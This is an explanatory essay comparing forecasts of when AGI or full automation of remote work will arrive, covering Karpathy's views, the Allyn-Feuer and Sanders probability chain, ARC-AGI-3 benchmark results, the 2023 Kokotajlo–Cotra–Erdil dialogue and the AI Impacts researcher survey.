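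Karpathy criticised reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. A model makes many attempts at a problem and gets a reward if the final answer is right. Training then strengthens every step of the successful attempts, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only one small signal about what was good in it.

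His best argument about time, drawn from his experience at Tesla, was that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the last. His team there gained two or three nines in roughly five years. At two years per nine, a system that is 90% reliable needs eight more years to reach 99.999%. Few office jobs require so much reliability, so the calculation fits driving or surgery better than writing reports. Still, it explains how an impressive demonstration can come many years before a product that people can leave unattended.

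In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since, which weakened one of his complaints. Better agents don't solve the problem of memory, but his forecast of a decade rested partly on faults that companies were fixing within months.

In October 2025 Karpathy forecast AGI in a decade, or 2035, the later of Leahy's two median dates. He considered himself optimistic compared with people who dismiss AI altogether, and he sounded like a sceptic mainly because many people around him expected AGI in two or three years.

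### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), published in June 2023, made the most detailed case for a long wait. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Other forecasters with long timelines, such as Ege Erdil, had different reasons.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean machines already working on a large scale, including in physical jobs, for under $25 an hour. Under their reading, an AI with human-level intelligence wouldn't count if it was too expensive to run widely, even if it wrote bestsellers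 and advised governments. They thought important steps towards AGI were likely by 2043 and transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the ones before it had happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
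| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

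Much of their evidence was how long easier problems had taken. They collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, 27 of which had already proved too early. They also cited researchers who had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm and expected to simulate it by 2014 or 2020, but the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. These are good reasons to expect delays, especially for work in the physical world. But software may spread sooner, because a program that drafts text can be useful with many faults, while car companies needed near-perfect safety before they could sell anything.

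The 16% for running costs lowers the result the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a brain did the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that better hardware would narrow the gap by a factor of 100 at most. For running costs to fall far enough, AGI would therefore have to need no more than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were 80% sure that it would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. A simple bell curve on a logarithmic scale then has a standard deviation of 4/1.28, or 3.1 factors of ten, and gives a 17% chance that AGI would need a thousandth or less, close to their 16%.

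The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought that 10^15 calculations a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain. Dividing the essay's figure by 100,000 raises the 17% to 74%. Critics also observed that programs already match people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing that the essay's estimate implies for the visual parts of the brain.

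### Replies to the calculation

Changing two of the ten probabilities shows how sensitive the total is. If the chance of low running costs is 74% and the chance of fast learning is 80% instead of 40%, the product is

0.40% × (74/16) × (80/40) = 3.7%

That is nine times the original answer, but it's still low. Making both steps certain only raises it to 6.2%.

The steps also affect each other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed few chips, so anyone who raises the chance of low running costs because AGI needs less computation should also raise the 46% for chips and power. Raising that figure to 90% brings the total to 7.2%. Someone who cares only about office work can also leave out the robots, which brings the total to 12%, inside the judges' range. This last increase comes from changing the event being forecast rather than from expecting faster progress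 in AI, because the essay's test also requires machines to do physical work such as plumbing.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accounted for dependence between events by correctly multiplying conditional probabilities. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and they thought AGI would make wars and regulation more likely. But such probabilities are hard to estimate, because few people can picture a world in which six unlikely things have already happened and then judge the likelihood of the seventh.

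Multiplying many probabilities gives a small result even when each step looks fairly likely. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten steps at 58%, the geometric average of the essay's estimates, multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover all the main routes to AGI.

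This defence works only if every step has to succeed separately, but a big success in one area can often make up for disappointment in another. If five independent advances are each equally likely to turn out better or worse than average, the chance that all five turn out better is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If AGI requires only that their total be above average, the chance is 50%. Algorithms, chip prices and factory output combine more like this total, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

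The five steps covering wars, pandemics and other possible derailments have a similar problem. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, so the method caps the chance of AGI by 2043 at 38% even if the technology is certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only events bad enough to delay AGI past 2043, but whether an event does that depends on when AGI would otherwise have come. A five-year war matters much more if AGI was due in 2041 than if it was due in 2031.

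The framework might also be wrong. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given a 10% chance that the judges' way of thinking was better than theirs, their estimate would have been between 1.4% and 4.9%. They could stay below 1% only by being very sure of their method. A fair conclusion is that cheap machines are less likely to be doing nearly all human work by 2043 than people tend to assume, but the essay doesn't justify odds of 250 to 1 against.

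### What the benchmark results change

Sceptics of language models helped design ARC-AGI-3, which makes it a useful test of their claims. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the goal, work out the rules and plan a solution. Humans solved all 135 games at the first release in March 2026, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

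After a correction, the best score that spring was 0.5%. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard test setup, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scoring formula makes such a rise look steeper. The score for each level is

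(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that completed every level with five times as many actions as the human would score 4%. One that needed only 26% more would score 63%. Even so, going from near zero to most of the available score in six months is real progress.

Astra scored even higher when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material. At the same level of effort, its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and its best result with these features was 99.9%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already accepted general settings like these as fair, provided they were available to every customer and not made for the test. The difference suggests that much of Astra's shortfall on the standard setup came from a lack of memory.

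Some of the gains may come from practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. There is no comparable result for Astra to show how far its ability extends.

These results count most against LeCun's claim that language models can't plan. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to choose its moves, which amounts to building a small world model. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which weakens the essay's doubts about fast learning, at least for tasks on a computer. Chollet can't easily dismiss the result, because he said in April, when scores were still below 1%, that any rapid improvement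 would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. The result is still compatible with his remark about pretraining, because OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning for Astra's abilities.

Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 count against the claim that such models can't do hard mathematical reasoning. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated in September. Its problems have answers that a computer can check, so a high score doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question.

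None of these scores has much to do with LeCun's examples of robots and cars, since the games have no friction, bad weather or broken parts. They also don't measure Karpathy's main concerns, which were whether an agent can remember what it learned last month or work for a year without a serious mistake. Nor do they show how much useful work AI does in ordinary jobs, where Ramez Naam has raised an objection based on workplace data. The newest models don't change this. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 59, but that index is made up of tests done on a computer.

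### Whether anyone can date AGI

Astra's results have strengthened the claim that "AGI" is too vague a term to put a date on. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes OpenAI as declaring the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's own definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzle games covers few of those skills. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work, so it is unclear whether the model meets the company's economic definition of AGI. Before Astra, Semafor reported that the physicist who coined the term and the head of Nvidia both thought AGI had already arrived.

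So many definitions of AGI are in use that a date alone conveys very little, which is a good reason to avoid the term. Forecasters can instead specify what they are predicting and how it will be judged. Marcus and Brundage, who disagree sharply about AI, agreed on ten tasks, a deadline and a panel of judges.

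## Three forecasters compare their reasons, November 2023

In November 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. *AI Timelines*, a post by Oliver Habryka on the forum LessWrong, contains the three-hour written conversation in which he asked them to work out why they disagreed.

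Their medians were late 2027, late 2036 and about 2063. The event they were forecasting doesn't require robots, and AI could meet the standard before any employer had replaced anyone with it. The three still differed about deliberate delay. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow AI by no more than a year, while Cotra included regulation and corporate caution in a general allowance for things being slow. Erdil was more concerned about obstacles he hadn't thought of.

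### Where the numbers came from

Cotra's number descended from her 2020 report, which used the brain to estimate how much computing an AI would need. The idea was not new. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10^16 operations a second, assumed that chips would keep improving, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Cotra's approach also counted the cost of training. In simplified form,

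training computation = C × D × H

where C is the number of calculations the model makes per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in seconds. With illustrative values of 10^15 for C and 10^13 for D, training on one-second examples takes 10^28 calculations. If each example lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days, training takes 10^34.

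Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford the training. Her median date for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, because progress had been fast, short training examples looked more useful than she had thought, and AI could be transformative with less ability than she had assumed.

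According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were nearly right, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at 30% and about two at 200%. Cotra had said in the report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Kokotajlo started from her model too, but he thought the brain was a poor guide to the size of model needed, and that training could consist mostly of short examples. In one illustration, he combined 100 trillion short examples with 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If a short example lasts about a second, the two sets contain equal amounts of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the amount of training. Making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would multiply it by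 a million. He said he could easily imagine the event happening in 2025, and had doubled the wait because things take longer than he expects.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would think a model of this type had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose a forecast like Cotra's gives an 80% chance within 40 years. Erdil's overall chance of 50% then implies about 20% if the model is wrong, since

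0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

With 90% confidence in the model, his chance would be 74%. He also gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175. He said he chose the exact median by intuition, as the odds at which he would bet.

### From short tasks to long ones

Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was good. If AI needs far more training to learn tasks with slow feedback, the success of language models at short tasks is weak evidence of how well they would do most jobs. Kokotajlo thought a modest amount of practice on long tasks, plus a few years of tinkering, would be enough for AI to learn them.

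Cotra was more worried about how poorly language models learned things that were new to them. When GPT-3 translated a sentence after seeing a few examples, it had already learned both languages, and the examples only indicated that the task was translation. People can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah. She thought an AI engineer might be more like a grizzly bear, which is born with good instincts for catching salmon. Such an AI could still transform research, but getting around its gaps would take extra computing and work. Erdil thought odd gaps would persist for longer, and mentioned reports that GPT-4 could barely play noughts and crosses. Commenters on *AI Timelines* found that the model could follow the rules but often missed winning moves.

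They agreed that it would matter if an AI trained on several other genres of video game played a first-person shooter for the first time and became decent after about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's view. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates, though Kokotajlo didn't think AI needed this ability.

AI did not come close to this in 2025, judging by how badly the leading models still did on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score that September is good evidence of the ability that earlier models lacked, although the games are turn-based and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar puzzles. Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. That is less like the proposed test, because the internet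 has many guides to Pokémon. AI agents were still far below a top player at the card game Slay the Spire, even with software built to help them play it.

AI became good at longer software tasks sooner than Cotra expected. In late 2023 and early 2024 she funded tests made of tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours, and she expected AI to master them in two to three years. By early 2025 AI seemed on track to do so in half that time. A commenter objected that on one set of cybersecurity tests, models failed almost every task that had taken humans more than 40 minutes. But those times came from the fastest professional teams, so most people would have taken longer.

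Cotra had also expected an assistant that could book flights and order shopping, but she still got almost no use from AI agents. She said her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's if such assistants had arrived along with the faster progress on tests. By August 2026 she was unsure whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and confident that none could organise a wedding for 100 guests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) finds that AIs are strongest at large software projects whose results a computer can check. Task length alone is therefore less of an obstacle than Erdil thought, but long tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback remain an obstacle.

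### AI that speeds up AI research

Kokotajlo expected AI to accelerate its own development well before it could do every remote job. GPT-4 could already program, and he thought his team at OpenAI could improve algorithms about ten times as fast with AI engineers who worked at ten times human speed. Companies could use such engineers internally without waiting for a polished product.

Cotra agreed about the direction but thought a tenfold gain was a lot to expect from the first system that looked like an engineer, because staff would have to reorganise their work around it and better code doesn't produce more chips. Erdil expected that by 2033 AI would help engineers a great deal but would still lose track of long problems, struggle to debug complicated programs and have poor judgment about research.

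Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six stages to find out which evidence would change the three forecasters' estimates. At each stage, all three gave their probability of AGI by 2027, assuming events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
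| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games well on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: an agent that keeps learning and doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Their answers up to mid-2025 imply similar views of the evidence. Over the first four stages, Kokotajlo's odds rose by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7, so most of their disagreement came from their starting odds. At the early-2026 stage, Erdil's odds rose by a factor of 44 and the others' by only about 2. Erdil explained that he had taken this stage to mean an AI running an entire laboratory. If the AI automated only the research, he said, he would raise his odds much less, or perhaps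 not at all.

In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the mid-2025 stage a few months late, except that models didn't yet learn continually. Erdil replied that he did not see a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years, so he must have imagined something more impressive when he gave that number. He had warned during the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge. The early-2026 stage clearly hadn't happened on time, since OpenAI's researchers were still supplying most of their key ideas that November.

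Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a clearer test of their disagreement over dinner. Kokotajlo doesn't write code, but he had ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, leaving him to design them and interpret the results. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years. Each would move towards the other's view if his own prediction turned out to be wrong.

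The four years had not run out by December 2026, but Kokotajlo looked likely to win, given Hinton's experiments with GPT and the research tasks that OpenAI's agents were completing without help. These results didn't quite meet the test, because a non-programmer would still have had trouble noticing when an experiment had gone wrong.

### Money, chips and data

In 2023 a developer could train a much larger model by buying more of the chips already on sale. Cotra expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, she expected growth to slow because it would require new chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before that slowdown. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not.

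Kokotajlo replied to the prospect of a chip shortage by saying that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms. He thought many easy improvements remained, and that AI researchers could find them even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In Erdil's typical future, training would hit supply limits in five to ten years, and progress in algorithms would slow along with it. AI companies would each earn perhaps $30 billion a year by 2033, making AI a valuable industry but not one that transformed the economy.

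None of the three named an observation that would settle the disagreement, other than whether the event they were forecasting came before the easy growth ran out. The earlier end of Cotra's range of three to four years passed in November 2026 without the event. Erdil didn't expect the supply limits to arrive until late 2028 at the earliest.

In a review of the dialogue about a year later, Kokotajlo said the gains from training on more text were apparently slowing for lack of data. He had expected this to happen later, nearer GPT-6. But companies found another source of progress in reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt cited OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as evidence that reinforcement learning could scale a long way, and said the models had shortened his timeline.

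Revenue grew much faster than Erdil expected. Greenblatt extrapolated in early 2025 that OpenAI would earn around $30 billion in 2026, and press reports that August put its annual rate above $40 billion. Customers are therefore willing to fund more chips than in the future Erdil considered typical, though higher revenue alone doesn't speed up factory construction.

### How much to trust a detailed scenario

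Cotra often found Kokotajlo's scenarios believable but thought he left too little room for things to go wrong. Under Hofstadter's law, a project takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Cotra and Erdil thought this should multiply the forecast time, while Kokotajlo said it was more like adding three years. He thought people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody would halve the slope of a steady trend in chip prices just to be safe.

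A commenter who reviewed the scenario in 2026 thought its popular agent had arrived in the second quarter of 2025 and the next stage in the fourth, each nine months late. He suggested multiplying all the scenario's waiting times by 1.7, but the equal delays slightly favor adding a fixed delay, as Kokotajlo did. The two methods give similar dates for the near future but different ones for superintelligence, which the scenario put in mid-2026. A nine-month delay moves it to spring 2027, while multiplying by 1.7 moves it to mid-2028. Two roughly dated stages are too little evidence to choose between the methods, and Kokotajlo said the scenario was a thought experiment that ran about a year faster than his real median.

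Erdil distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions, however good they sounded, because he could easily have missed something. He had once treated a calculation in Cotra's report based on the computing done by evolution as a solid upper limit, and only later noticed that it lacked a correction, which turned out not to matter but could have. Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing about them was a better guide to the truth than calling a conclusion "wild". He said he would change his mind if he found other scenarios more plausible, and asked the others to write some.

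They also disagreed about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain around 2010. Cotra thought Moravec looked very good because he had seen that AI would become interesting once computing was plentiful. Erdil pointed out that his timing could still be far off. If the event came in 2037, near Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of the 22 Moravec predicted.

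A detailed story has uses even if it is unlikely to come true. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is valuable. In the 2023 dialogue, discussing the scenario showed that Erdil interpreted automated research differently, which the medians alone could not have shown.

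### Erdil's argument since 2023

Erdil has shortened his timeline, though he still expects a longer wait than most people in the field. In a later comment on the dialogue, he moved his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within 10. In his podcast with Barnett, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), he discussed a different event, American economic growth above 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median as 2055 to 2060.

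In his essay, Erdil estimates that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when AI revenue could reach that level. As a proxy for AI revenue, he uses the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Nvidia's revenue was about $100 billion in 2024 and would have to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, that would take under eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. The revenue of internet companies doubled yearly in the 1990s, then its growth rate fell by about a factor of ten. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate drops by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil suggests, AI revenue would take more than 30 years to reach $20 trillion.

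He also reached 20 years by a second method, which resembles Cotra's use of the brain. If chip prices keep falling at their current rate, $10 trillion a year would by then buy about 10^26 calculations a second. Assuming each brain performs 10^15 a second, that is around ten times the computing power of all living people. Erdil thought AI would initially need at least as much computing power as the workers it replaced, because its advantage shrinks on the tasks people do best. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps.

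Erdil still doubted that AI could cause an explosion in its own abilities through better software alone, because researchers need chips to test ideas and many improvements only work at a large scale. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without a large increase in chips. A critic replied that he had ignored what happens when AIs become much faster and smarter than any person. The critic argued that a world whose smartest inhabitant was an average human, thinking fifty times more slowly, would surely invent things more slowly than ours.

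The slowdown in revenue hasn't started. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. If revenue kept doubling every year from that rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032, close to the fast extrapolation in Erdil's essay. He argued that such growth rarely lasts, and one more year of it is only modest evidence that he was wrong.

Erdil has since left Epoch to join Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Fortune reports that Mechanize's website advertises the $60 trillion the world's workers are paid each year. Raising money would be easier for the company if automation looked close, so his long timeline isn't convenient for it.

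### Whose expectations came closer

Progress since 2023 has mostly fallen between Kokotajlo's expectations and Cotra's. Erdil had said AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. In 2026 several systems got a perfect score. Erdil wrote that year that the world looked like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and that he had been too pessimistic because he was guarding against a bottleneck in scaling. Cotra also found that AI was passing the milestones she had set in January 2026 faster than she predicted, by 30 to 50%.

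Erdil was right about some of the unevenness. He had predicted that AI would pass the Turing test in casual conversation but be unable to take over an ordinary job, and that "AGI" would become a less useful term as different tests for it gave different results. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried AI on his own remote work. It built a working web interface for an economic model, but with too many errors and missing parts for him to use. He gave a 50% chance that AI would do this properly on the first try by late 2027, which is also Kokotajlo's median date for nearly all remote jobs.

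Erdil gave progress at least this fast a 20 to 25% chance. If Kokotajlo's view gave it 50%, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by 2 or 2.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then put about 70% on Kokotajlo's, which still leaves a serious chance that Erdil has the better model. Erdil could also have underestimated progress in the 2020s and still be right that human-level AI will take a long time, because much of his long timeline came from the possibility that scaling would stop working before AI could do everything.

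Kokotajlo has become less confident in the date he gave in 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers, which is later than his old median for 99% of remote jobs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a small change. Cotra's date of 2036 could turn out closest, even though she underestimated the pace of progress in software and mathematics, if AI takes another ten years to work reliably on tasks without easily checked answers.

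## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. Most of them had given the subject little thought, whereas Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who compared the reasons for their own forecasts a month later, had each spent hundreds of hours on it.

### The survey of October 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes what they believe was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They invited people who had recently published at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Of those invited, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

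Respondents to the survey predicted when two events would happen. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents had to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to say when automation would be possible, which could be long before employers adopted it.

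The pooled answers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, assuming no major disruption to science. In the previous survey, in summer 2022, the 50% date was 2060. Between the two surveys, the 50% date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

A 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey, but it leaves a lot of room for error. If the people who didn't answer gave HLMI only a 26% chance by 2047 on average, the figure for everyone invited would be about 30% instead of 50%. A reader raised this kind of objection when AI Impacts announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the project's methods favourably with those of a larger survey that had a 4% response rate, but this doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond believed.

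Grace and colleagues tried to keep people with strong views from dominating the survey. They paid respondents and revealed little about the subject beforehand. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, and 95% of participants finished the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That low share is reassuring about bias, but it also means that most of the forecast dates are quick guesses.

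The change between surveys is more reliable than either date, because a bias that affects both surveys equally cancels out. The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the 2022 one, but researchers who published in the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample. The most likely cause of the 13-year change is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys.

Respondents barely changed their forecasts for particular tasks. The survey listed 39, including folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. Forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in a similar 2016 survey, although the HLMI forecast was 14 years earlier. Respondents may have expected the hardest tasks to follow quickly once AI could help with research. They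 may also have felt that everything was speeding up without working out what that meant for each task.

The predicted order of the tasks was also doubtful. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems. According to VentureBeat, they expected such theorems to take 22 years, and a solution to a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems to take 27. Less than three years after the survey, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Finding and proving a new theorem is harder than solving the FrontierMath problems, but mathematics has clearly not lagged as far behind as respondents expected.

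The survey's median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly right. According to this argument, AI that did nearly all research could make technology advance over ten times as fast within five years.

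### Every task or every occupation

The pooled forecasts put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, though it should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most very soon after. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, since the survey assigned its topics at random and the forecasts used 1,714 answers about HLMI but only 774 about FAOL. But two large random groups should still give similar dates for nearly the same event.

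Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can explain very little of the gap. The forecast probability of HLMI passes 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051 in a reanalysis by Adamczewski. If the two events are the same and fear of disruption explains the gap, respondents must have thought there was at least a 60% chance that a war or some other disaster would keep AI from arriving by 2051, and they gave no sign of such pessimism elsewhere.

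The preceding questions better explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). They had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it, so they had just considered the hardest case when they reached the FAOL question. Someone asked about "every task" might instead imagine a very capable general-purpose machine without considering the jobs it would have to do.

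Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. AI Impacts could test the second explanation by asking half of a future sample the same lead-in questions before the HLMI question. If that half gave an HLMI date decades later than the other half did, the earlier date would be due in large part to respondents not having considered jobs such as plumber and surgeon.

Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in another 19 years. This favours the earlier date, because 19 years is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. However, an area such as image recognition could reach human level long before a machine can do everything.

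### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey also asked each timing question in two forms. Half of the respondents got a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The others got a number of years, such as 20, and estimated how likely the event was by then. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median answers differed greatly between the two forms, although a person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both.

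| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

When respondents were asked for a year, their median answer gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. When they were asked for a probability, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. For FAOL, respondents who named a year gave a 10% chance within 40 years, while those who named a probability gave a 10% chance within 50. After pooling, HLMI reaches a 50% chance in 17 years with the first form of the question and 34 years with the second. The headline date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to roughly 2040 and 2057.

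Part of the reason may be that only one form of the question lets people express serious doubt. Someone who thinks HLMI will probably never happen can answer 0% or 5% for any number of years. If the question asks when the chance will reach 90%, they have to name a date, and most people will choose one within a few generations. Some respondents instead gave enormous numbers, which is why the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

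The years in the question may also influence the answer. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years could take them as a hint about which dates are reasonable, and give high probabilities only for the last one. Adamczewski found the effect for shop assistants too, so it isn't limited to distant or vague events. Respondents who were given the year 2043 put the median probability that AI could replace shop assistants by then at 50%, but about 85% of those who had to name the year when the probability would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

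### From individual answers to one curve

No respondent drew a whole curve. Each gave three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to those points. They then averaged the curves at every date:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

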